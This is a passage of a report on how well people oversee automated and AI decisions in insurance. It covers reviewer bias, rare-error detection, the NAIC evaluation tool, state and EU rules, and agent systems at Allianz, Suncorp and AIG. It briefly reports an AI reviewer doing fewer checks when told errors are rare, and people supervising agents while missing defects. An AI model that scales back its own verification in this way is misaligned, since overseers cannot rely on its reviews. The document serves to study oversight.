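An insurer should therefore find out how often its reviewers disagree with each other before it counts their disagreements with a model as the model's errors. In Munich Re's data on accelerated life insurance, reviewers chose a different risk class in 19% of cases. Two underwriters probably agree more often on a risk class than on a dollar price, since there are only a few classes. But suppose two underwriters separately classified the same 300 files and disagreed on 30. If they were equally reliable and made unrelated mistakes, each would be wrong about 5% of the time, and roughly five of the 19 percentage points would come from the reviewers' errors.

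Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise. The average of four underwriters' prices varies half as much as one underwriter's price. As Kahneman pointed out, averaging doesn't remove an error all the underwriters share. Michigan's fraud examiners would probably have done very well in a noise audit, because they all had to apply the same faulty rule.

The 55% figure also comes from expensive, specialized policies, so it is a poor guide to how much people would disagree about a routine car claim. The underwriters set their prices from scratch, but people who check automated decisions often see the computer's answer first, which may make them agree with each other more often without making them right more often.

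### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should make a person doubt it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An underwriter who accepts a wrong risk class from the software makes a commission error, and an investigator who ignores a suspicious claim because the software did not flag it makes an omission error.

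*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
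|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did best, but they still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals made significantly less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The review also found that showing the reasons for a recommendation does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong one.

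More training may make reviewers less prone to automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written cases and found that the odds of this bias were 91% lower at the higher level of training. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study had so few residents.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favorably. Cigna's doctors worked under similar conditions when a nurse had already recommended a denial.

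### Recruiters and bankers advised by a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals who oversee an algorithm. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans, while the "fair" version left both out.

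The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from the fair system, and a third from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

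The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who worked without AI favored women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair system, while those using the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

However, the professionals often went against the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

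Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that an insurer's oversight works. Staff who almost never disagree with a model may lack the time or freedom to do so, but these professionals disagreed constantly and the model's bias still affected their choices. They often overrode it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, both of which would probably help most insurance reviewers.

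### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people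 and concluded that wandering attention explains most of the misses.

Suppose an insurer's model makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer reads them all. If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, 30 remain. If the reviewer catches only 40%, 60 remain, and the reported error rate falls from 0.7% to 0.4% although the true rate is still 1%. A fall in detection can therefore look like an improvement in the model.

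With Wolfe's figures, a better model still leaves far fewer errors after review, even though the reviewer misses a larger share of them. A model that made 5,000 errors would leave 350, because the reviewer would miss 7% of them. A model that made 100 errors would leave 30, even with 30% missed. But the reviewer adds less protection than tests on files full of errors would suggest.

In life insurance, the most harmful errors are also the rarest. Reviewers often find small differences in risk class, which gives them good reason to stay alert for those, but they seldom see an applicant the insurer should have declined.

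### Planting known errors

An insurer can make errors seem more common by adding known ones to the reviewers' work. Airports already do this with software that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. The screener then learns that the threat was artificial. Screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the effect of planting extra targets on students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planting extra targets raised detection of the ordinary ones from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, with two kinds of target, planting one kind did not help students find the other. Planted fraud cases might therefore help a reviewer catch fraud but not data-entry mistakes.

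The method also takes reviewers' time away from real files. A quarter of the displays in those experiments were planted, and at that rate a team that can check 120 files a day would have time for only 90 real ones.

Planting fewer errors may not improve detection much, but it still measures it. If an insurer plants 100 errors over a year and its reviewers catch 40, their detection rate is about 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. If they also found 40 real errors, the insurer can estimate the true number:

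**40 errors found ÷ 0.40 = 100 errors**

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and the reviewers' findings are correct. An insurer also can't plant a kind of error it doesn't know about.

Feedback on planted cases has a different effect from feedback on every case. Becker and colleagues concluded that planting cases works because it makes targets seem more common. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the prevalence effect worse, probably because it keeps confirming that nothing was wrong.

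Encouraging reviewers to look harder can also make them see errors that aren't there. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But the bursts also increased false alarms. That matters when most decisions are correct. In the example with 10,000 decisions, a reviewer who wrongly overturned just 1% of the 9,900 correct ones would create 99 new errors, almost as many as the model made. False alarms did not rise in Becker and colleagues' experiments, though searching for a letter T leaves less room for doubt than reading a claim.

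### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's answer can't be swayed by it. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman and Sibony recommend that people record their judgments separately before they discuss a case, because a group tends to move toward the first speaker's view. Pui and Feddersen describe a similar problem in insurance. When an underwriter refers a case to a more senior colleague, the way the underwriter presents it can hide important risks.

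The argument is sensible, but Kahneman and Sibony offer it as a principle, not as the result of a trial with automated advice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives a reason for caution, because the generic system influenced participants even though they had all stated which characteristics they valued before seeing any recommendation. They had committed only to general preferences, though, and the system might have influenced them less if they had first made a decision on each applicant.

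Having underwriters decide before seeing the model's output also takes as long as working without a model. Doing this for every case would probably be impractical, but an insurer could do it for a random sample. Life insurers come close to this with random holdouts, as long as the underwriter doesn't know which class the algorithm chose.

### Second reviewers and more time

If two reviewers each catch 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%:

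**1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64**

If two reviewers each had a 40% chance of catching any given error, independently of each other, 36 of 100 errors would remain after both reviews, compared with 60 after one. But if 40 of the errors are obvious and the rest are nearly invisible, the second reviewer will find only the same 40 as the first. At Cigna, a second doctor repeated the first decision's mistake on Nick van Terheyden's blood test.

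Experiments on pairs have given mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. Still, a second reader may be at least as good as planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases did not detect more cancers than screening by two people.

An AI system could be a cheaper second reviewer, but it may check less when told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written financial summaries and could look up nine lines of company accounts to check them. In 120 reviews, doubling the error rate that the researchers gave it led to about 1.5 more lookups. This measures effort, not missed errors, and checking less when told that errors are rare may be a sensible use of time. An insurer could avoid the problem by requiring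 the AI to check every line.

Giving reviewers more time does not by itself ensure that they catch errors. Forcing searchers to wait before they answered did not eliminate the prevalence effect, nor did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. A minimum time per file would have prevented Cigna's 1.2-second denials, but a reviewer can spend four minutes on a file without paying attention.

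Rewards may help reviewers pay attention. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. Insurers that score reviewers on cases per hour reward speed rather than finding errors.

### From the laboratory to insurance staff

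Many experiments on automation bias probably exaggerate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Three used experts doing something close to their real work, and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

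A trial with practicing doctors supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors who received the assessment didn't simply copy it. But it doesn't show what they would have done if the assessment had been badly wrong, which is when an insurer most needs its reviewers.

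Insurance staff are probably less prone to automation bias than online workers, but they may not be immune. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions misled them badly.

Expertise seems to offer less protection against the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

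Unlike a mammogram, an insurance file may contain no visible sign of the error. To find it, a reviewer may need to compare two documents, question a rule or phone someone, and experiments on visual search are weak evidence of how well people do these things. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study closer to this kind of work, in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible warning, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Rereading Michigan's fraud files under the agency's own rules would also have been a generic check.

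## What insurance regulators require of human oversight

Regulators in the US, the EU and Canada mostly require insurers to document how they manage their models and to control the riskier ones more strictly. For medical denials, some US laws also specify what kind of person must make the decision. Almost no regulators set a minimum review time or require insurers to check a random sample of decisions.

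### The NAIC's model bulletin

On December 4, 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a template that state regulators can issue under their own names. Alaska issued it in February 2024 and Delaware a year later, according to the NAIC.

The bulletin mostly applies existing law to AI. Connecticut's version, the Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), says that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with the law like any others, and that insurers should have a written program for governing AI. JD Supra lists some of what Connecticut expects the program to cover, including documentation of predictive models, repeated testing for errors and bias, and regular assessments for drift (a model becoming less accurate as conditions change), though "regular" could mean every week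 or every three years.

Each insurer decides how strict its controls should be, based on its own assessment of the risk to consumers. One factor in that assessment is how much humans are involved in the final decision. This is sensible, but it gives insurers an easy way to make a system look safer. A doctor signed every PxDx denial at Cigna, so PxDx would have done well on this factor.

### The questions in the NAIC's evaluation tool

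The NAIC wrote a set of questionnaires for state examiners to check whether insurers follow the bulletin. It first called them the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make their purpose clearer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

Version 5.0, which appears in the meeting materials of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four exhibits.

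| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area of the business, the number of models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact, and a model inventory |
| B | A description of its program for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist |
| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its limitations, how the insurer tests it, the date of the last test, and any regulatory action over its use |
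| D | The source and use of 25 types of data, such as income, criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis |

The narrative version of Exhibit B contains the question most relevant to human oversight. For systems that directly affect consumers, insurers should state whether there is a "human in the loop", whether the volume of transactions is high, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. An insurer could truthfully answer that a person is in the loop without revealing how long that person spends on each case.

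Examiners also have to rely on insurers' judgment of which models belong in Exhibit C, because each insurer sets its own criteria for high risk. The NAIC states that the questions about an insurer's program do not create new requirements, so an examiner who gets a worrying answer must find grounds to act in other laws.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August 2026 that "a human is in the loop" was the most consistent answer he received to questions about AI governance. He mostly heard it in conversation and had not seen much documentation. He suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a better question, though one example would show only that an intervention is possible. The share of reviewed results that people changed would be much more informative.

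### What insurers objected to

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose 275 member companies hold 93% of the industry's assets, sent detailed objections in December 2025. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), ACLI asked regulators to develop the tool further before testing it on companies. It wanted participation to be voluntary, with no penalties during the pilot and no unfair use of findings in later examinations. It also wanted stronger confidentiality, a separate tool for financial examinations, and the removal of Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome.

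The complaint about the burden is reasonable, because companies fill in Exhibit D separately for each line of business, and an insurer with three lines in 12 states could have to fill in 36 copies. ACLI proposed that regulators accept anything the company had given another state in the previous 12 months. Version 5.0 allows regulators to do this if the answer is still current, but doesn't require it.

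ACLI also wanted Exhibit A to leave out algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions, which would have removed many of the systems that people are supposed to oversee. Among the life insurers' pricing models in the NAIC's 2023 survey, ACLI's wording would clearly have covered only the 5 that ran alone, not the 24 that suggested an answer to a person. Version 5.0 treats both groups as directly affecting consumers when the decisions relate to consumers. Under ACLI's wording, an insurer could also have avoided reporting an automated denial system by having someone sign its output.

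Regulators had debated at their own meetings whether to cover only high-risk models with a direct impact and whether to coordinate requests through a lead regulator (NAIC, 2025).

### The pilot in 12 states

The pilot began in March 2026, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin took part. Hilton reported in December 2025, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, that regulators expected ten insurance companies to participate. Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate inquiry.

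Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* says states could tailor the pilot's questions, rely on their examination powers and, in some cases, make participation mandatory. The industry therefore did not get a fully voluntary pilot, although state regulators were free not to use the tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*.

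Feedback from the pilot led to version 5.0. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the changes, lists an explicit request for a model inventory and a new question about whether the company can explain its models' decisions. The guidance about humans in the loop and staff cuts was also new. Companies that use the checklist must now give the document and page where each policy appears, which makes it harder to claim a policy that doesn't exist.

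Companies now also count generalized linear models, which the earlier auto and home surveys left out, and they count them separately from generative and agentic AI and from other machine learning. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September that the NAIC was widening the pilot's scope. The change should make it harder for an insurer to leave out a pricing model by calling it ordinary statistics.

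The NAIC planned to collect comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September and on version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider a final version at its fall meeting. Individual insurers' answers are confidential, so the public can't use them to compare how many people check decisions at each company.

### Colorado's governance rules

Colorado has binding rules on how insurers govern models that use external consumer data, such as credit scores or shopping habits. Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and Colorado extended it to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025. The board or one of its committees must oversee the insurer's governance framework, senior managers must answer for it, and a group from several departments must help run it. The insurer must also inventory and monitor its models and report to the state.

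The rules are meant to prevent unfair discrimination, such as charging people more because of their race. They would be less useful against a denial system that treats everyone equally badly. But a group that includes both lawyers and data scientists might have caught the differences between what Australian insurers promised and what they charged.

### Laws that reserve medical denials for clinicians

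California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. AI may help, but it must not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

Requiring a clinician to consider a patient's medical history is stricter than requiring a doctor's signature, because the clinician has to open the file. An examiner could check the computer logs to see whether that happened. If the logs showed 50 denials in ten seconds and no open files, the insurer would find it hard to argue that it had complied.

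Medicare Advantage insurers must also have a physician or another appropriate professional review a request before denying it on medical grounds. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but can't end that care based on the prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient's condition. This guidance applies directly to tools such as nH Predict, but an examiner would still struggle to tell whether a coordinator had reassessed the patient freely or to meet a target.

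Other states have since passed their own versions.

- Texas has banned automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly" since September 2025. This could apply to software that selects the claims to deny, even if a doctor signs them afterward.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually since July 2026. The director must use independent judgment and can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation.
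- Maryland requires health insurers to review the performance of AI used in these decisions at least once a quarter.

Arizona's wording would help a doctor who, like Debby Day at Cigna, receives a denial that a nurse has already drafted, but it doesn't address productivity scores.

Some laws instead let customers ask for human review. Hinshaw's *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity* describes one that provides "meaningful human review" on request after an adverse automated decision. Reviewing decisions only on request costs insurers much less than reviewing every denial, but, as with appeals, few people are likely to ask.

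### Europe and Canada

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when insurers use it to assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Claims decisions are not in this category, so a European health insurer could face stricter rules for software used to set premiums than for software used to deny a claim for an operation.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the insurer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These conditions resemble the competence and influence that the Federal Reserve wanted in bank validators. Article 26 does not list time as a condition, although "support" could reasonably include it.

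The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this kind of system. Insurers can therefore use such models for another 16 months without meeting the Act's human oversight requirements, though other laws still apply.

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion covers insurance AI that the EU AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, including most claims, fraud and car-pricing systems. It advises national supervisors on how to apply existing insurance law to these systems. Under the opinion, insurers should assess each system's risk, then choose suitable measures for matters such as fairness, record-keeping and human oversight. They should also give staff clear responsibilities and adequate training throughout the system's life. The opinion gives supervisors a useful list of topics to raise, but no figure for judging whether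 an insurer has too few staff.

Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027 and applies to banks and insurers under federal supervision. It explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods as models. An institution must give each model a risk rating, which determines how thoroughly people independent of the model's developers review it. E-23 covers far more models than the validation rules in Solvency II, but the institution chooses each rating.

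### Bank guidance without generative or agentic AI

SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance for US banks that replaced SR 11-7, does not cover generative or agentic AI. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a medical file. Agentic AI pursues a goal over several steps without needing a person's input at each step. Banks still have to manage the risks of these systems, but the guidance does not explain how.

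Many insurers copied SR 11-7's definition of a model into their own policies. An insurer that did the same with the new scope could have no validation rules for some of its least predictable software, even though state examiners ask it to count those systems in Exhibit A. It would be safer to keep them in the inventory and write additional rules for them.

### Connecticut's rules on testing and stopping AI

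Connecticut has acted twice in recent months. In September 2026, it announced rules on AI in two health plans for public employees (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). The plans have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

In December, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims. Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026).

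Ongoing testing could catch a fault that appears after the first validation, such as one caused by a change in the data. The power to halt a system would limit the damage, but it would help most with actions everyone agrees the system should not take, such as paying a claim above its limit. Michigan's agency could have switched off its fraud system at any time, but the system was doing what the agency had authorized.

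### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires of people | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | US states that adopt it | A written program, with controls matched to the risk | From 2024 in the first states |
| Regulation 10-1-1 | Colorado life, car and health insurers | Oversight by the board and a group from several departments | November 2023 (life), October 2025 (car and health) |
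| SB 1120 | Medical denials in California | A decision by a qualified clinician | January 2025 |
| EIOPA opinion | Most other insurance AI in the EU | Clear responsibilities and training | Issued August 2025 |
| Guideline E-23 | Federally supervised Canadian insurers and banks | Independent review matched to each model's risk | May 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Trained people with authority to override and stop the system | December 2027 |

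None of these rules sets a ratio of reviewers to decisions, a minimum review time or a sampling rate, and neither does version 5.0 of the NAIC's supplement. Maryland requires quarterly reviews, but of the tool, not of individual cases. The AI Act does set a minimum number of reviewers for one use outside insurance. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

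The time limits insurers face usually encourage faster reviews. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide standard prior-authorization requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet them by spending less time on each request.

The laws on medical denials in effect require 100% coverage, because a clinician has to decide every case. The average time per case then depends on staffing. Suppose an insurer issues 1.2 million medical denials a year and has 12 doctors, who each spend 1,320 hours a year on them (six hours a day for 220 days). They have an average of 47.5 seconds per denial, assuming they spend no time on cases they approve. An examiner could calculate this from two staffing figures and the number of denials, without opening any files. The NAIC's supplement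 doesn't specifically request these figures, but an examiner can add them.

### The case for proportionality

Proportionality means matching the amount of oversight to the risk, and every approach in the table except the clinician laws relies on it to some degree. Imsirovic gave regulators five things to consider: how important the decision is, how much the system can do alone, whether the insurer can explain the result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on an outside supplier. A tool that makes simple policy changes may need fewer controls than the same kind of tool paying claims.

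A single minimum would ignore these differences. If every denial had to take four minutes, a doctor would have to spend as long on an obvious duplicate bill as on a disputed scan. This would leave less time for harder cases or raise premiums. A minimum can also become a target. An insurer that gives doctors six minutes might cut this to four once a regulator had declared four acceptable.

Some numbers are easy to manipulate too. An insurer could meet a limit on models per validator by merging two models and counting them as one. If doctors had to spend an average of one minute on each denial, a doctor could sign 90 denials in one second each and spend almost ten minutes on each of another ten. The doctor would meet the requirement, but 90 patients would have received no real review.

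### The case for numerical minimums

The main problem with proportionality is that the insurer usually assesses its own risk and saves money by rating it low. An examiner who disagrees has to argue about what "commensurate" or "meaningful" means, whereas with a numerical minimum the examiner only has to compare two numbers.

Minimums also protect insurers that want to review denials properly. If one company pays doctors to spend four minutes on each denial and its competitor pays for one second, the careful company has higher costs, and its customers may never notice the difference. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage.

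The manipulation is possible partly because the average time is the wrong measure. Regulators could instead ask what share of denials took less than ten seconds, which in the example above is 90%. A quick denial isn't necessarily wrong, so a high share would work better as a reason to investigate than as an automatic violation.

The strongest candidate for a fixed minimum is probably a random sample of denials, set as a number of cases instead of a percentage, as Munich Re advises for holdouts. A minimum of 300 cases per system, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 hours to review. An insurer with 20 such systems would need only slightly more than one full-time reviewer.

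This would be a modest cost for a large insurer, and a small insurer with few denials could review them all. Regulators would still have to specify who reviews the denials. Reviewers who had to apply the insurer's existing rules could check all 300 cases carefully and never discover that one of those rules was wrong.

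## AI agents in claims and underwriting and how they differ from earlier insurance models

Cigna's software compared two codes and Michigan's compared wages with benefits, and each made the same comparison in every case. An AI agent may take different steps from case to case, using software tools such as a policy database or a payment system. Insurers have only started to use agents for claims and underwriting. In a 2026 survey by Sapiens, which sells insurance software, 16% of insurers had adopted them and 67% expected autonomous AI within three years, according to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026).

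### How Allianz's agents handle spoiled food

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims from customers whose food spoils when a storm cuts the power. These claims are small, but they arrive in large numbers when staff are busy with damaged houses. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of a customer in Adelaide who claims A$250 online after a 20-hour power cut.

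1. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security.
2. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food.
3. A weather agent looks for a storm that matches the claim.
4. A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
5. A payout agent works out the amount.
6. An audit agent reviews the process and summarizes the other agents' decisions.
7. A claims handler reads the summary and decides whether to pay.

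Allianz uses Nemo, a system of AI agents, for claims under A$500. The agents finish their work in less than five minutes, and Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (March 2026) reports that these claims now take less than a day instead of about seven days.

Neither account gives the number of claims, the number of reviewers, the time they spend on each claim, or how often they or the agents are wrong. Without those figures, nobody outside Allianz can tell how much the human review adds. Suppose a storm brings 5,000 claims in a week and each reviewer spends 30 hours that week on them. Allianz would need 14 reviewers if each claim took five minutes, but only two if each took 30 seconds.

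The reviewer also starts from a summary that one of the agents wrote. If the weather agent looked up the wrong suburb, the summary might state only that no storm matched the claim. A link to the weather record would let the reviewer spot the mistake in seconds.

Allianz's description of the human role has changed too. In 2025 it stated that "payout decisions are never automated". In 2026 it said that experienced handlers receive potential rejections, but no longer mentioned a person confirming every payment. People may still confirm every payment, but if they don't, Nemo now resembles the prior-authorization software that can approve requests but not deny them. That is probably a sensible design for claims this small.

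Allianz calls keeping a human in the loop a core principle of all its AI applications, yet its German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. People there handle the cases where the software has low confidence. "Human in the loop" can therefore mean that a person decides every claim or that people review only about half of them.

Managers at Allianz compare the agents' output with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. This works if the people who decided those claims judged the evidence for themselves. If they mostly accepted the agents' recommendations, the outcomes will match the output even when the agents are wrong.

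### Reviewing only the rejections at Suncorp

Suncorp, one of the insurers in ASIC's discount review, planned to use five AI agents for parts of its claims process. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* describes a design in which agents record and route new claims, check coverage, send out contractors and calculate settlements. Kranthi Nekkalapu, who leads Suncorp's AI practice, wanted a person to review every claim the agents would reject.

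Nekkalapu also described agents that can work out what caused a loss "with 99 percent accuracy". In his example, a storm blows a tree onto a retaining wall, the tree damages a pipe, and the water ruins carpets in a garage. Coverage depends on whether the cause was the storm, the tree's impact or the leak. The article doesn't explain how Suncorp measured the 99%, or who decided which answers were right.

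Suppose the agents assess 10,000 claims, 500 of which the policy doesn't cover, and get 100 wrong. If half of the errors are wrongful rejections, the agents reject 450 claims correctly and 50 wrongly. Reviewers checking the rejections then read 500 files, and one in ten contains an error, even though the agents are 99% accurate. This is a good use of their time because they see half of the errors by reading 5% of the claims, and errors this common are easier to catch than rare ones.

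Nobody reviews the 50 claims that Suncorp should not have paid. Underpayments also go unreviewed, because a settlement that is A$2,000 too low still counts as an approval. Customers may not notice underpayments, just as they did not notice the missing discounts, so Suncorp would also need to recalculate a random sample of the settlements.

### Automating tasks and keeping decisions

Insurers often describe the division of work as software doing tasks and people making decisions. *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) reports that claims managers prefer this arrangement. Chris Newman, the chief executive of ACORD Solutions Group, which supplies data technology to insurers, thinks it is sensible to have guardrails and a human in the loop instead of automating everything. He also warned that insurers can't justify a black box's decisions to a regulator (Blosfield,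 2026, *Insurance AI’s Next Test*). *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) notes that fully automated decisions remain rare in commercial underwriting.

The line between a task and a decision is blurry, though. In Nemo, agents determine whether the policy applies, whether there was a storm, whether the claim looks fraudulent, and how much to pay, so a reviewer who accepts all four answers has little left to decide.

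AIG, a large US insurer, plans to let the software that coordinates its AI agents determine when human oversight is required, according to Coverager's *AIG AI*. Its Lexington business, which uses the company's generative AI tool, has already received over 370,000 submissions (requests for cover), against a goal of 500,000 by 2030, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG’s Zaffino* (2026). AIG's chief executive told investors that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the next phase would coordinate many specialized agents, as Musselwhite (2026) reports in *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*. Some agents will supply information, some will give advice from past cases, and some will criticize the others' recommendations. If the coordinating software fails to recognize a difficult case, no person will see it. AIG could measure how often this happens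 by having underwriters review a random sample of the cases the software did not pass on.

The US home insurer Hippo designed its AI claims workflow to handle 30–35% more claims with its current staff, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026). Staff would then spend 23–26% less time per claim. That reduction may come entirely from paperwork, or partly from the time people spend judging claims.

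### How software developers supervise agents

Insurers publish very little about how closely their staff supervise agents. The best data come from software developers, who started using agents earlier. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, studies how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. (Anthropic also has a partnership with Allianz, which includes building agents for the insurer's operations.)

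Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, which can work well as long as they notice mistakes.

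Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions overall, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Insurers that sort models by risk try to give the hardest ones more attention, not less. The figures are rough because Claude classified the actions, and a person who appears to be involved may be doing very little.

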